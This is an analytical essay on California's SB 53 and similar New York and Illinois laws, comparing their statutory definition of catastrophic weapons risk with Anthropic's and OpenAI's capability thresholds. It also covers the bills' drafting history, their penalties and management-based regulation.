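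The clearest case of borrowing is an amendment from July 2025. The bill of 8 July required developers to describe their tests and mitigations, but not their thresholds. The working group's report had quoted two company documents that discussed thresholds. In one, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. In the other, from April 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to its High threshold in biology and that it expected them to reach it soon.

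The Assembly committee quoted both passages from the report and concluded that the bill's focus on tests and mitigations might not be enough. It called thresholds "ubiquitous throughout the foundation model ecosystem" and argued that outside experts could test models against published thresholds to verify what developers reported. Wiener then agreed to require developers to disclose their thresholds. The practice can be traced from the companies' documents through the expert report and the committee's reasoning to the text of the bill.

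The committee was right that the best-known developers used capability thresholds, but "ubiquitous" was an exaggeration, since three of METR's twelve companies still had none in December 2025.

The bill also borrowed a smaller detail from industry, its revenue threshold. The July amendments limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million, a figure the committee noted Anthropic had recently mentioned when describing its own transparency framework. The Legislature raised the threshold to $500 million in September.

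The weapons clause has no comparable history. The committee had OpenAI's biological threshold, which refers to novices and known threats, when it amended the bill, but it did not add that wording to the definition. The phrase "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon was already in the 8 July text and did not change before the bill became law.

The committee came closest to explaining the phrase when it wrote that, before frontier models, each of the listed capabilities would have required expert-level knowledge. It contrasted a search engine that directs someone to information about deadly pathogens with a frontier model that guides a user in making a previously unknown one. This suggests that "expert-level" describes the knowledge the model supplies, whoever the user is. The example doesn't fit OpenAI's levels very well, because a model that helps an ordinary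 user make an unknown pathogen combines the novice users in the High level with the new threats in the Critical level.

### The definition in July and September 2025

SB 53, as Wiener introduced it in February 2025, was largely a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. He added the duties to publish protocols and report incidents in July, after the Senate had passed the earlier version 37–0. He and the Assembly committee agreed on further amendments at a hearing on 16 July, and a final set on 5 September produced the text that became law.

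| | Bill of 8 July | Committee amendments of 16 July | Final text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Where the weapons clause appears | In a separate definition of "dangerous capability" | In the same separate definition | Inside the definition of "catastrophic risk" |
| What the clause describes | A model's "capacity" to provide expert-level assistance | The same capacity | A model "providing" expert-level assistance |
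| The developer's own thresholds | No duty to describe them | A duty to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities and for catastrophic risk | A duty to describe thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Reaching one of those thresholds for the first time | Not a reportable incident | A reportable incident | Not a reportable incident |
| Information that is already public | No exclusion | No exclusion | Excluded if accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model |
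| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |

In all three versions, property damage of more than $1 billion could substitute for the casualties. The committee did not explain why it halved the casualty figure. Neither number seems to come from a company's policy, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

The separate definition of "dangerous capability" was the part of the bill most like a developer's threshold, because it described what a model could do and set no minimum number of casualties. Under the 16 July amendments, a developer would have had to publish a threshold for CBRN capability, explain how it would test for that capability, and disclose whether a model had reached the threshold. Those duties would have covered a model that could give expert-level help with a chemical weapon, even if the worst foreseeable attack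 would injure only twenty people. The final text has no category for a dangerous capability that falls short of catastrophic risk.

The July amendments also went further than any other version in giving legal force to the developers' own definitions. A developer would have had 15 days to tell the attorney general when a model first reached one of the thresholds in its protocol. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report its first model to reach High in biology, a threshold OpenAI defined itself. But developers sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold because they cannot rule it out, and a company in that position could have denied that the model had "attained" the threshold.

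The reporting duty was gone by September. The Assembly committee explained that the amendments had narrowed several categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

The committee listed the merging of the two definitions among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". It gave no more specific reason, so the merger doesn't show that legislators thought capability thresholds were a bad idea. The final text kept the duty to describe those thresholds and still refers to whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". But since September the only danger the statute defines is catastrophic risk, and that definition specifies a scale of harm, which most developers' weapons thresholds do not.

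The change from a model's "capacity" to a model "providing" help probably matters less than it seems, because the definition still concerns foreseeable risk, so a developer has to consider what its model could do for someone in future. Another small edit may matter more, because the final text counts only harm from a single incident, while the 8 July bill counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose a group used a model's help to poison thirty people in each of four cities. Under the July bill, this could have been one scheme with 120 victims, enough to meet even the higher threshold of 100. Under the final text, each city might be a separate incident with thirty victims, too few to meet the threshold.

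These September edits mostly moved the definition away from the companies' policies, which don't require the harm to come from one event or set a figure like 50. The exclusion for public information moved it closer, since the exclusion and developers' baselines both discount what people could have found without the model. This similarity may come from the working group, which had advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee cited this advice when it explained the definition in July, but did not link the exclusion to any company's baseline.

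### The frameworks' form and the thresholds' wording

The drafting history supports an objection to the claim that SB 53 codified industry practice. The Legislature adopted the form of the companies' frameworks, in which a developer publishes its method, assesses its models and reports the results, but it did not adopt any company's description of the danger. The statute contains nothing like CBRN-3 or OpenAI's High threshold.

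Supporters can reply that the form of industry practice was the part worth adopting. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic praised its reliance on disclosure, in contrast to the "prescriptive technical mandates" the company saw in SB 1047. The companies also had no common wording to adopt, so copying either Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold would have forced the other company to use a rival's definition.

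Thresholds also change faster than statutes. If the Legislature had written CBRN-3 into the law in September 2025, California's law would have contained a threshold that Anthropic replaced five months later. Requiring a company to publish its current thresholds avoids this problem.

The Legislature's September changes are further evidence for the supporters. It dropped independent audits, which were not established practice and for which the committee had acknowledged in July that the market was underdeveloped. It also replaced a duty to publish assessments of the risk from a company's internal use of its models with a duty to send confidential summaries to the state. The July bill had required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", while the final text requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic. Three business groups with members in the technology industry,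 including the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked legislators for changing the level of detail. Opposition drove these changes, but they left the framework duty closer to what companies were already doing, and perhaps less demanding. Anthropic wanted later rules to require more detail about tests and mitigations than SB 53 does.

The description fits some parts of the law much better than others. Several companies already published a framework and a report on each new model. But the law also requires developers to report incidents to a state agency, protect employees who report dangers, and pay up to $1 million for each violation, duties that a voluntary policy could not impose. Independent checks returned in 2026, when California enacted SB 813. According to the California State Senate's announcement, SB 813 sets up organisations to assess AI systems for developers that choose to take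 part.

New York did not need California's example for the general form of its law. Its original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed before SB 53 had a thresholds clause, already required safety protocols and incident reports. New York later took California's definition of catastrophic risk. The legislators who wrote the state laws still look to companies for new commitments. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that in September 2026 Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading developers to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification.

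The reply about form explains the framework duty well but not the definition. If legislators had wanted only the form, they could have required each company to publish thresholds for whatever severe risks it considered important. Instead, they defined the risk themselves, with a casualty figure and a "single incident" rule that the developers' weapons thresholds do not contain, and required the thresholds in each framework to address that risk. Anthropic's claim that SB 53 formalised existing practices is therefore largely right about what developers must publish. The claim is much weaker about the weapons harm they must assess, because the legislative record does not trace the definition's wording to any developer's policy.

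## The case that the laws measure something else

A company could test a model carefully against its own weapons threshold and still not know whether the model poses the risk defined in California, New York and Illinois law. The states' definition and the developers' thresholds differ in what is judged, whose help counts and how much harm is required. Some differences are only in the wording, but others change whether a model counts as dangerous.

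### The definitions, element by element

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High level are the closest counterparts to the statutory weapons clause, because both concern existing weapons and people with little training. The table compares them with the definition the three states share. The OpenAI column uses the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI is rewriting.

| Element | State laws | Anthropic's CB-1 | OpenAI's High |
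|---|---|---|---|
| Thing judged | A foreseeable and material risk from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model | An ability of the model | An ability of the model |
| Safeguards | Probably count, because they change the risk | Do not count | Do not count |
| Who gets the help | Anyone | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a STEM degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
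| Quality of the help | "Expert-level" | Must "significantly help" | Must be "meaningful" and enable the novice to succeed |
| Baseline | Whatever is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, except from foundation models; no date | None stated; CBRN-3, its predecessor, used 2023-level online resources | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, known or new | Chemical and biological, known | Chemical and biological, known |
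| Stage | Creation or release | Creating or obtaining, and deploying | Creating |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No figure in the threshold; the framework as a whole concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
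| Causation | The developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm | The model could help; no harm has to follow | The help is "counterfactual", so the novice would not have had it with the baseline tools |

### Risk and ability

A catastrophic risk depends on the model, but also on how many people want a weapon, how well the company screens their requests and how well it protects the model's weights from theft. If one company offered a model through a monitored service and another published the weights of an identical model, both models would be on the same side of CB-1, but the second company would probably create a much larger risk in the statutory sense.

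OpenAI leaves safeguards out when it measures capability. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, it tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software. It treats even this result as a lower bound, since users may later find better techniques. A separate Safeguards Report lists how harm could happen, the protections against each possibility, and the remaining risk. Better safeguards can lead OpenAI to release a model rated High for capability, but they can't lower that rating.

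The statutory definition does not mention safeguards, but they probably still count, because a deployment that blocks nearly all dangerous requests is less likely to contribute to an attack than one that answers them. The rest of the law fits this reading. In the text AGORA reproduces, a large developer must describe its thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and then how it applies mitigations based on the results. "Could pose" describes the model before safeguards are added, and "catastrophic risk" describes what might happen once they are in place.

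A company could therefore truthfully report that a model has crossed CB-1 and that it poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53. To support the second claim, the company would need evidence about security as well as refusals, because the definition includes "storage" and a chatbot's filters no longer restrict the model once someone has stolen its weights.

Some summaries of the laws, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's, list expert-level weapons help as a risk in its own right, without the scale of harm that the definitions require. A definition without that requirement would be close to a capability threshold, so readers of these summaries would miss the difference between the two.

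The distinction also affects which arguments are relevant. AI Lab Watch considers chemical and biological misuse relatively low-stakes when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably happen first, someone will notice, and the company can withdraw the model. A developer could use this argument to lower its estimate of catastrophic risk, but not to decide whether the model meets CB-1 or High. The argument is also risky to rely on for the worst weapons, since the first misuse anyone notices could be large.

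### The two readings of "expert-level assistance"

"Expert-level assistance" could mean help as good as an expert would give, or it could mean help that is useful to an expert.

If expert-level assistance means help as good as an expert's, the recipient's own training doesn't matter, and a student who gets the guidance an experienced specialist would have given has received it. This reading comes close to CB-1 and High, which concern giving people with basic training help they would otherwise lack. OpenAI's framework describes its biological and chemical category as including "access to expert knowledge and assistance with laboratory work". In June 2025, when OpenAI expected its next models to reach High, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was worried about "novice uplift". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that models could not yet create completely unknown biological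 threats.

Even on this reading, the statutory phrase describes the level of the help, while CB-1 and High describe its effect on the person who gets it. A model could provide expert-level assistance without reaching High if novices lacked the practical skill to follow its advice. It could also reach High without providing expert-level assistance, if patient explanations at the level of a good undergraduate tutor got some novices past the point where they would have given up.

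If the phrase means help that is useful to an expert, the developers' higher thresholds are the closest match. OpenAI's Critical level includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and Anthropic's CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams with support from recent PhDs. But "useful" is vague. Most current models can probably save a scientist some time on routine reading, while very few, if any, enable work that the scientist could not do without them.

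Anthropic's own assessments raise a similar difficulty. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's decision on its model Claude Mythos 5.1, says the company assesses whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate expert researchers". But the policy's wording for CB-2 mentions only substitution, which is much harder to achieve than acceleration.

The clause is better read as covering help as good as an expert's. In ordinary English, a professional-level translation is one as good as a professional would produce, not one made for professionals to read. The California Assembly committee's comments on the bill support this reading because they contrast the model's help with what once required expert knowledge. Limiting the clause to help for experts would also exclude help for novices making known weapons, which is the main danger developers' lower thresholds address.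 The broader reading still covers experts, as long as the model helps them as well as a skilled colleague would.

The statute doesn't say which experts set the standard for expert-level assistance. Suppose a field has 50,000 people with a relevant PhD and 300 leading specialists. A model that advises as well as a typical PhD would meet the standard if all 50,000 count as experts, but not if only the 300 do. Under the stricter standard, the clause would be closer to CB-2 than to CB-1, because CB-2 also depends on whether a model can replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. However, nothing in the statute suggests that the Legislature had only the leading specialists in mind.

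### The baseline mismatch

SB 53's exclusion for public information and OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 both discount help that people could have got anyway, but they use different reference points. A model's answer can therefore count under one test and not another. Suppose that in 2026 a model explains something that first appeared in a free review article in 2024. The explanation is excluded under SB 53 because the article is public. It counts as new help under OpenAI's High level because the article wasn't available in 2021. It would also have counted under CBRN-3, with its 2023 baseline. Whether it counts under CB-1 depends on a comparison that Anthropic has not specified.

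Suppose the explanation has never appeared in any article, but a chatbot could already give it in 2023. SB 53's exclusion does not apply, because the only other source is a foundation model, so the explanation counts under SB 53. It also counts under High, but not against CB-2's baseline.

Because SB 53's baseline has no date, a risk can drop out of the definition without any change to the model. If a journal published the same explanation next year, the model's answer would become public information. The developer would then be adding less to what anyone could find, but the world would be no safer and might be more dangerous. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this, although it means a model can keep counting as dangerous for information that has since become easy to find.

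Chatbot-written text makes the statutory baseline harder to apply. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public forum, the forum is not a foundation model, but the answer came from one. The statute does not settle whether the exclusion then applies. Read literally, it might, and developers' own models would gradually add to the information that developers could discount. This would defeat the apparent purpose of leaving foundation models out of the comparison, so a court might well look at where the text originated.

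SB 53's exclusion also concerns information, while developers compare what people can do with and without the model. Suppose 100 people with science degrees attempt a harmless stand-in task, and five finish it with a library and the internet of 2021, while 30 finish it with the model. OpenAI would have good evidence of counterfactual help, even if every fact the model supplied had been in the library. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that the help consisted of public information. The exclusion probably does not apply if the 25 extra people benefited from a synthesis that was not itself public, but someone would have to read what the model told the participants to find out.

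OpenAI, Anthropic and SB 53 also treat rival models differently. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. Anthropic promises in its risk reports to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own models add little to the danger from everyone else's. SB 53's exclusion is closer to Anthropic's approach, because a developer can't treat a rival's chatbot as a public source. A developer might still argue that its contribution is not "material" if five rival chatbots would have given the same help. Accepting that argument would leave the words "other than a foundation model" with almost no effect.

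### Stages, weapons and causation

Whether a model's help counts can also depend on the stage of the attack. Suppose a group already has a chemical weapon and a model gives the group expert-level help only with releasing it. The statutory clause covers this because it refers to "creation or release". OpenAI's High level refers only to creating a threat. CB-1 requires help to create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, so on a literal reading, help with deployment alone is not enough.

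OpenAI's testing is broader than its wording here, since its biological evaluations cover five stages from the first idea to release. Anthropic's descriptions of CB-1 vary. In its September 2026 account of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", which leaves out obtaining and deploying one. CB-1's full wording includes help with obtaining a weapon that already exists, so in that respect it is broader than SB 53, which mentions only creation and release.

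The state definition covers radiological and nuclear weapons, but CB-1 and High do not. OpenAI's reasons for leaving them out are mostly practical: the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, the physical barriers are large, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. These are good reasons to expect a small risk, or to leave the testing to governments, but the legal definition still includes these weapons. A developer that considers the risk immaterial would need some basis for saying so other than its chemical and biological results.

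The state laws require a weaker causal link than High does. If a model raises a trained group's chance of success from 50% to 60%, it may well contribute materially to the attack, but it hardly enables a group that already had an even chance. New York's original RAISE Act required a stronger link than either. Before New York amended it, the Future of Privacy Forum explained that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it. A model likely to lead to one extra attack in ten years would probably not have met that test in any given year, but it could still pose a material risk under the wording New York has now adopted.

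### Three invented cases

The following examples show the combined effect of these differences. In each, a large frontier developer owns the model, the weapon is known, and the help does not consist of publicly accessible information.

| | State laws | CB-1 | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A helps novices, but safeguards stop 99% of attempts | Probably counts, depending on what gets through | Counts | Counts |
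| Model B saves experts time and does nothing for novices | Arguable | Does not count | Does not count |
| Model C helps a novice carry out a chemical attack that seriously injures 60 people | Counts if the help was expert-level and material | Probably does not count | Counts on the wording, though OpenAI could object to the scale |

Suppose 1,000 people with science degrees try each year to get Model A's help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands. Without safeguards, the model would enable ten who would otherwise fail. That is enough to meet the CB-1 and High thresholds, however good the safeguards are.

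If the safeguards stop 99% of these people and nobody tries again, the expected number falls from ten a year to 0.1, or one extra weapon every ten years. Most people would consider that a material risk for an attack of this size. If the safeguards stopped 99.999%, the expected number would be one every 10,000 years, and the developer could reasonably say the risk was not material. The statute doesn't define where between these two rates the risk becomes material.

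Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts may also stop far fewer than 99% of people, because people can try again. Someone who tries 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If all ten dangerous users did this, about six would succeed each year, and the safeguards would have removed only a little over a third of the risk. In practice, a company might ban them after a few attempts. An assessor applying the state definition would need to know how many attempts these users could make, but that number would not affect whether Model A had crossed CB-1 or High.

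Model B helps a team of specialists finish a weapon in six months instead of ten. If the police have a 10% chance of discovering the project each month, the team's chance of finishing undetected is about 53% with the model and 35% without it. This looks like a material contribution, even though the specialists already knew how to make the weapon. Whether it is also "expert-level assistance" depends on what the model did. Work as good as a skilled colleague's would qualify on the better reading, but fast clerical work would qualify only if the phrase means help that is useful to an expert.

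Model B does not meet CB-1 or High, because it does not help people with basic training. It does not meet the higher thresholds either, because the weapon is not new. Real models are harder to classify. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's thresholds, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1, citing information that could save even experts substantial time. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic was using a benefit to experts as evidence about novices. That can be reasonable, but only if novices can understand the information well enough to use it.

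Model B is also close to a real case. In June 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

The attack in Model C kills nobody, but its 60 serious injuries are enough to meet the state definition. Because the harm has happened, the attack would also be a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report. Small changes in the facts could reverse this result. For example, if 15 of the injuries were minor, only 45 people would count, too few to meet the definition.

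CB-1 depends on what the weapon could do, not on how many people were hurt in one attack. A weapon whose worst plausible result is about 60 injuries probably lacks "serious potential for catastrophic damages". But Anthropic's shorter description of CB-1 from September 2026 has no damage condition, and Model C would fit it. High's wording would also cover Model C, since the model enabled a novice to create a known chemical threat. OpenAI could reply that its framework is meant for harm to thousands of people. If the weapon had been radiological, the state definition could still cover the model, but neither company's threshold would.

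### Different jobs, and the gaps that remain

A developer could reply that nobody should expect the tests to match, because they have different purposes. Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to add protection, while the statutory definition sets which risks they report on and makes their reports easier to compare.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had created the Preparedness Framework to guide how it identifies progress in capability and plans its response. In May, it had said that the framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements, which it addresses in a separate document. Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not in any statutory sense, and that it too addresses laws such as SB 53 separately. In its findings, the Legislature described a different purpose for the law. It acknowledged that the major developers already publish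 frameworks, but called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because not all developers' reports are consistent or sufficient.

A company has good reason to ignore safeguards when deciding whether a model has crossed an operational threshold. If safeguards counted, a model might fall below the threshold because of its filters, and the company would then have no reason under its policy to keep them. Removing them would put the model back above the threshold. A company avoids this circle by assessing the model's capability first, then the risk that remains with safeguards in place. SB 53 follows the same order, with capability thresholds followed by mitigations, and allows "multiple-tiered thresholds".

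Because their purposes differ, developers' thresholds also need to change more often than legal definitions. Constantin reported that OpenAI is rewriting its framework because the company thinks it no longer fits the systems it is building. A legal definition that changed whenever a company's models did would make it hard to compare one year's reports with the next.

This reply mostly removes the mismatch between risk and ability. The statutory term most closely matches the assessment that comes after CB-1 or High, not those thresholds themselves. OpenAI's Safeguards Report includes the risk that remains once protections are in place, and Anthropic's risk reports analyse "remaining absolute risk". Anthropic similarly recommends that a developer with a CB-1 model be able to argue that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more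 likely to cause catastrophic harm.

These later assessments still use the companies' ideas of harm. OpenAI assesses the remaining risk of *severe* harm as its framework defines it, and Anthropic generally reserves "catastrophic" for something even worse. Either company could show that such a disaster was very unlikely without saying much about the risk of an attack like the one in Model C.

The reply also works only where the company's threshold is at least as broad as the legal definition. A company can use a broader threshold to find models that need a closer look, and then conclude that some of them pose no catastrophic risk. CB-1 and High are broader in that they ignore safeguards and don't require a single incident. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is usually broader too, since it excludes less information than SB 53. These differences create extra work for the company but don't cause it to miss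 risks.

A narrower threshold can miss a risk entirely. CB-1 and High don't cover radiological or nuclear weapons, or models that save specialists time on known weapons. Read literally, they don't cover help with release alone either. CB-1 may also miss attacks that harm more than 50 people but too few for the damage to count as "catastrophic". A different purpose doesn't excuse these gaps if a developer relies on the same thresholds to comply with SB 53, which requires thresholds for capabilities that could pose the risk as the state defines it. A developer with only a CB-1 or High result would have nothing to report about a radiological weapon, and its result for Model B wouldn't cover the experts the model helps.

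## The case that the laws let developers define compliance

The states fixed the harm that developers must assess, but they let each developer choose how to measure the danger. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. One topic is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Legislature did not set a minimum score, name a test, or specify what kind of user the model would have to help.

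On this view, the detailed definition of catastrophic risk has very little effect, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act hold a company to a standard it writes itself. A company could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model reaches it for ten years, then follow its framework perfectly and never have to add a safeguard.

### From threshold to penalty

A developer's duties under SB 53 build on one another, so a weak early choice affects all the later duties. The table uses AGORA's copy of the law's text.

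| Step | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The definition of catastrophic risk | How to read words such as "material" and "expert-level", until a court does |
| Threshold | A duty to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds | Which capabilities, users and baseline to consider, and how high to set the level |
| Assessment | A duty to describe how it tests against the thresholds and how it uses third parties | Which tests to run and how to interpret them |
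| Mitigation | A duty to describe how it applies mitigations based on the results | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
| Release | A duty to describe how it reviews the results and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use | Whether to go ahead |
| Transparency report | A summary of the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, by the time of release | How much detail to give |
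| Penalty | The kinds of violation and the maximum amount | Much of what counts as a violation, through the promises in its framework |

The law specifies the harm, the report and the penalty, but for the steps in between it mostly requires the developer to describe what it does. Even the transparency report depends on the developer's earlier choices, because it covers only assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework.

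The developer can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers will often have a good safety reason to redact details of their weapons thresholds, but redaction makes it harder for outsiders to judge how demanding a threshold is.

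SB 53 still requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, as well as publish it. If the developer breaks a promise about safeguards in that framework, the attorney general can sue, whereas breaking the same promise in a voluntary policy could bring only bad publicity.

### What the states can penalise

California's penalty clause applies to a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document", report a critical safety incident, or follow its own framework, or that makes a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the clause does not apply to them.

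The New York State Senate bill lists the same four failures, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three violations could cost a company $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. New York can also charge $1,000 a day if a company does not file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. Neither law has a rule for counting violations, so a developer that skips a promised test on five models might have committed one violation or five.

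New York and California both considered larger penalties. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat, ten times the current amounts. The committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. They would have capped penalties for the least serious violations at $10,000.

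Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can face a $1 million penalty, so it would be less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. Delaying an important model by a few weeks could easily cost more. The prospect of a public lawsuit may deter companies more than the penalty does.

The rule on false statements works differently from the other three grounds. It applies to any frontier developer's claims about catastrophic risk, and to a large developer's claims that it follows its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a careless company is not protected just because it was sincere.

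This rule depends on the state's definition of catastrophic risk, not the developer's threshold. Suppose a company announces that its model is below its biological threshold and therefore poses no catastrophic risk. If the company's staff had good evidence that the model could materially contribute to an attack killing hundreds of people, the attorney general could challenge the claim about catastrophic risk even if the model was below the threshold, and wouldn't have to show that the threshold was too high.

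A company can avoid that problem by making only the first claim. In the comments on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary of the law, one reader worried that the rule gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk. Another guessed that it would be hard to prove in court that a statement was not made in good faith. A third pointed out that companies must publish their frameworks and risk assessments anyway, but the first replied that they could still say less in interviews and blog posts. These are readers' impressions, not legal analysis, but the worry seems reasonable. A company's safest statement about weapons risk is often a narrow one about its own threshold, which tells the public less about the risk the state defined.

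### An undemanding threshold, honestly followed

Suppose a company decides that a model crosses its biological threshold only if it enables nine out of ten people with no scientific training to complete a harmless task that stands in for making a weapon. In the company's test, 40% of the volunteers with the model succeed, compared with 2% of those without it. The company publishes both figures, correctly reports that the model is below its threshold, and releases it with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic would very probably treat the same model as having crossed its CB-1 threshold, and OpenAI would very probably treat it as having crossed its High threshold.

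The company has published its framework, followed it and told the truth about the result. The attorney general could still argue that the framework isn't a "compliant document". SB 53 calls for thresholds to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and this framework misses a model that helps four in ten untrained people. Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

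But the company would probably win, because the clause refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which describes what the company does and sets no standard for how well it does it. The Legislature also stated that it intended "to create more transparency". The same sentence mentions developers taking "due care", but only as something that safety will partly depend on. A court that read the act liberally to promote transparency might require the company to explain its threshold more clearly without requiring it to lower the threshold.

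The attorney general could also invoke the duty to describe how a framework incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the company wrote that it incorporates none of them, the attorney general could argue that it has no approach to describe. The company could avoid this by adopting a recognised standard in another area, such as cybersecurity, without changing its weapons threshold.

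It would also be hard to show that the threshold departs from an industry consensus, because developers disagree about which users to consider, what baseline to compare against and how much help matters. They come closer to agreeing that a company should have thresholds, which this company does. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in the transparency report. The company would take a bigger legal risk by claiming that its threshold was industry best practice, since someone could check that claim.

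A missing threshold is easier to challenge than a high one. If a framework sets no threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons, the attorney general can point to the gap without proving what the right level would be. The company would have to explain how it identifies those capabilities, or why it thinks its models can't pose that risk. The threshold clause is therefore probably better at making companies cover every kind of weapon in the definition than at making them set strict thresholds.

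Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further, arguing that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from stating, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". This seems slightly overstated. The statute defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a statement that the company has no protocols seems unlikely to qualify. But a short protocol with an almost unreachable threshold probably would, so ARI's main point still holds.

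New York's requirement to describe thresholds "in detail" would make little difference to this company. It might have to explain why it chose nine in ten, but it would not have to choose a lower number. The bill gives examples of what New York's new office might add by rule, and they are reporting and publication requirements, not minimum safety levels.

The company could still face claims under other laws. SB 53 and the New York bill both preserve existing legal duties and remedies, so victims of an attack might sue for negligence and use the published 40% as evidence. The New York bill does not itself let private people sue, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The threat of a negligence claim gives a careful company a reason to choose a threshold it can defend, but it could also encourage a less careful one to run fewer tests so that it has no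 such figure to publish.

### Management-based regulation

California's approach is an example of management-based regulation (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*, 2003). This kind of regulation requires firms to plan for a public goal, and sometimes to carry out the plan, but lets them choose how to reach the goal. Governments can instead tell firms what equipment or methods to use, or set the result they must achieve.

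American food safety rules require a meat or fish processor to identify hazards, find the points in its process where it can control them, set a limit at each point and keep records. The processor chooses the limits, much as an AI developer chooses its thresholds. But if the processor ships contaminated food, it can be in violation however good its plan was. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer whose model contributes to a catastrophe must report it, but the catastrophe is not itself a violation of the act.

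Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit problems where the government cannot easily measure results and where firms are too varied, or change too fast, for a single technical rule. Frontier AI fits the first condition well, because catastrophic attacks are so rare that a year without one is very weak evidence that a model is safe. It fits the second less well, because only a few companies build these models and their products are broadly similar. But the technology changes quickly, and Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a form of variety.

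Regulators let a firm do the planning because it knows more than they do, but the approach can fail for the same reason. Coglianese and Lazer show this with a simple model in which planning costs a firm C and carrying out the plan brings a payoff M. The firm learns M only after it has planned, so beforehand it has only an expected payoff, E(M).

- If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out to be positive, the firm plans and acts without any law.
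- If E(M) is less than C but M would be positive, the government only has to require planning, because the firm will then act in its own interest.
- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out to be negative, the firm plans voluntarily but needs a penalty to make it act.
- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the government has to enforce both planning and action. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

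Requiring firms to act on the problems they find can also discourage them from looking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to the firm. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning.

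SB 53 requires both planning and action, the combination recommended in the model for the hardest case. But the law sets no minimum for the plan, so a developer can write one that promises very little. If one company promises to run five named tests before each release, a rival promises to run "appropriate" tests, and each runs four, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The law can therefore penalise a company for being specific, while a vaguer rival that did the same work avoids a penalty. Coglianese and Lazer expected this kind of result, writing that if a regulator can't evaluate how firms plan, firms will probably carry out plans that minimise their own costs.

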